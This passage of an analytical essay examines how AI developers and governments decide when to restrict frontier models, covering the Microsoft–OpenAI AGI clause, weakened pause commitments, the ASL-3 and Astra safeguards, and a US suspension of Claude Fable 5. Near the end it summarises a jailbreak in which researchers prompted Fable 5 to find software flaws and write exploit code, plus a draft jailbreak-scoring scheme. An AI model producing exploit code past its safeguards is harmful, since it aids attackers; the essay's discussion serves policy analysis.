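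This definition leaves room for dispute, including over how much work counts as "most" and which humans the systems must outperform. A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced it with a financial measure, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test was whether systems *could* earn this sum, the companies could still have disagreed about whether it was met long before the money arrived. The test also measures business success at least as much as intelligence, since a company could make $100 billion from a modest model with enough customers and nothing from a far more capable one that it gave away.

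The companies changed the decider in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Several things depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
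- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

The panel could refuse to confirm a premature declaration of AGI, which protected Microsoft because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring early. But the announced terms didn't give the panel a way to start the process itself, so if OpenAI had built AGI and said nothing, the panel would have had no declaration to verify.

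That gap mattered little in a contract where OpenAI had good reasons to speak up, but it would be serious in a safety rule, because a developer facing an audit or a pause would prefer to stay silent. A safety panel would need the power to open a case itself and to demand evidence. It would also need a definition of the threshold. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would have decided that AI had reached human level, and the October announcement contains no answer.

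In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced further changes to the terms. Its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. That is the natural reading, since the main payments and rights now depend on dates, although the announcement doesn't mention AGI or say that the clause has gone.

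The companies said the new terms provided certainty. Even with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, they found it easier to agree on a year than on when a machine had become generally intelligent. A regulator can't rely on a date alone, because a date doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. But it could use one as a backstop, for example by requiring an audit when a model reaches a threshold or after twelve months, whichever comes first.

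### Promises that gave way

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause whenever the required safeguards weren't ready in time. The new policy doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

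A reasonable argument for both provisions is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, less careful developers may release the same dangerous models. But the provisions also make the strength of a company's promise depend on its least careful competitor. Suppose two companies have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a third releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3. The first two could each lower their safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent some of this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

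A company that has dropped a promise to pause may still slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed pre-training its next model. No published threshold triggered that delay or OpenAI's halt to training in September, so rivals and regulators could not predict these decisions and can't tell whether the companies would make them again.

### Promises that held

Other commitments did lead to action. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards its policy called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not established this.

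OpenAI did much the same with Astra. It tightened its controls before it was sure the model was Critical, then in September 2026 limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

In both cases the developer went on to sell the model, with safeguards that cost money and blocked some legitimate requests. Keeping a promise to stop development would cost much more, particularly if rivals have made no such promise. These cases are therefore good evidence that developers will sometimes restrict a model at their own expense, but poor evidence that a developer would obey its own rule if the rule required it to stop for a year.

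### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most forceful government response so far did not follow a published threshold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the American government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

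Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

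Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which was much less capable than Fable 5.

On this account, the government issued its order because of a finding about Fable 5's safeguards, not the discovery of a new capability. Capability still mattered, because Anthropic described Fable 5's sibling model, Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have been dangerous. But the government had helped test those safeguards before the launch, and it issued its order only after the report of a bypass.

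Both documents come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to present the suspension as a mistake. The government may have had information it didn't share with the company. Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials misjudged a minor jailbreak or feared that it would lead to a worse one.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. There was no published standard for starting or ending the suspension.

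Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but says they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

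The Amazon jailbreak shows why such scores would still need interpretation. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what other models could do and would score very low on the first criterion. But Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anybody could do that, so it might score high for ease of use and discoverability. The draft doesn't yet explain how to combine the scores. A sensible rule would give ease of use little weight when the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new.

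### Where action followed

In three of these cases, someone with authority over a model restricted it. Nobody had to settle what intelligence is or prove that the model would cause a disaster. The developer acted in the ASL-3 and Astra cases, where it controlled the model, had a published threshold and could keep selling the model. The government acted in the Fable 5 case, where it could give orders to the company but had no published threshold. Authority therefore seems to have mattered more than a rule written in advance, though a rule might have made the government's decision easier to understand and challenge.

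Nobody had a duty to respond to the Turing test or the Nature comment, and little followed from either. The AGI clause and Anthropic's promise to pause had a different weakness, because the companies that had agreed to them could rewrite them, and did when the terms became inconvenient. A developer can't repeal a statute on its own, although it can lobby for weaker terms.

Three actions are too few to show which of these conditions matters. They involve two companies and one government over 16 months, and all three concern weapons or hacking. They are also only the cases that became public. A developer that concluded its model had crossed a threshold but did nothing would have little reason to announce it.
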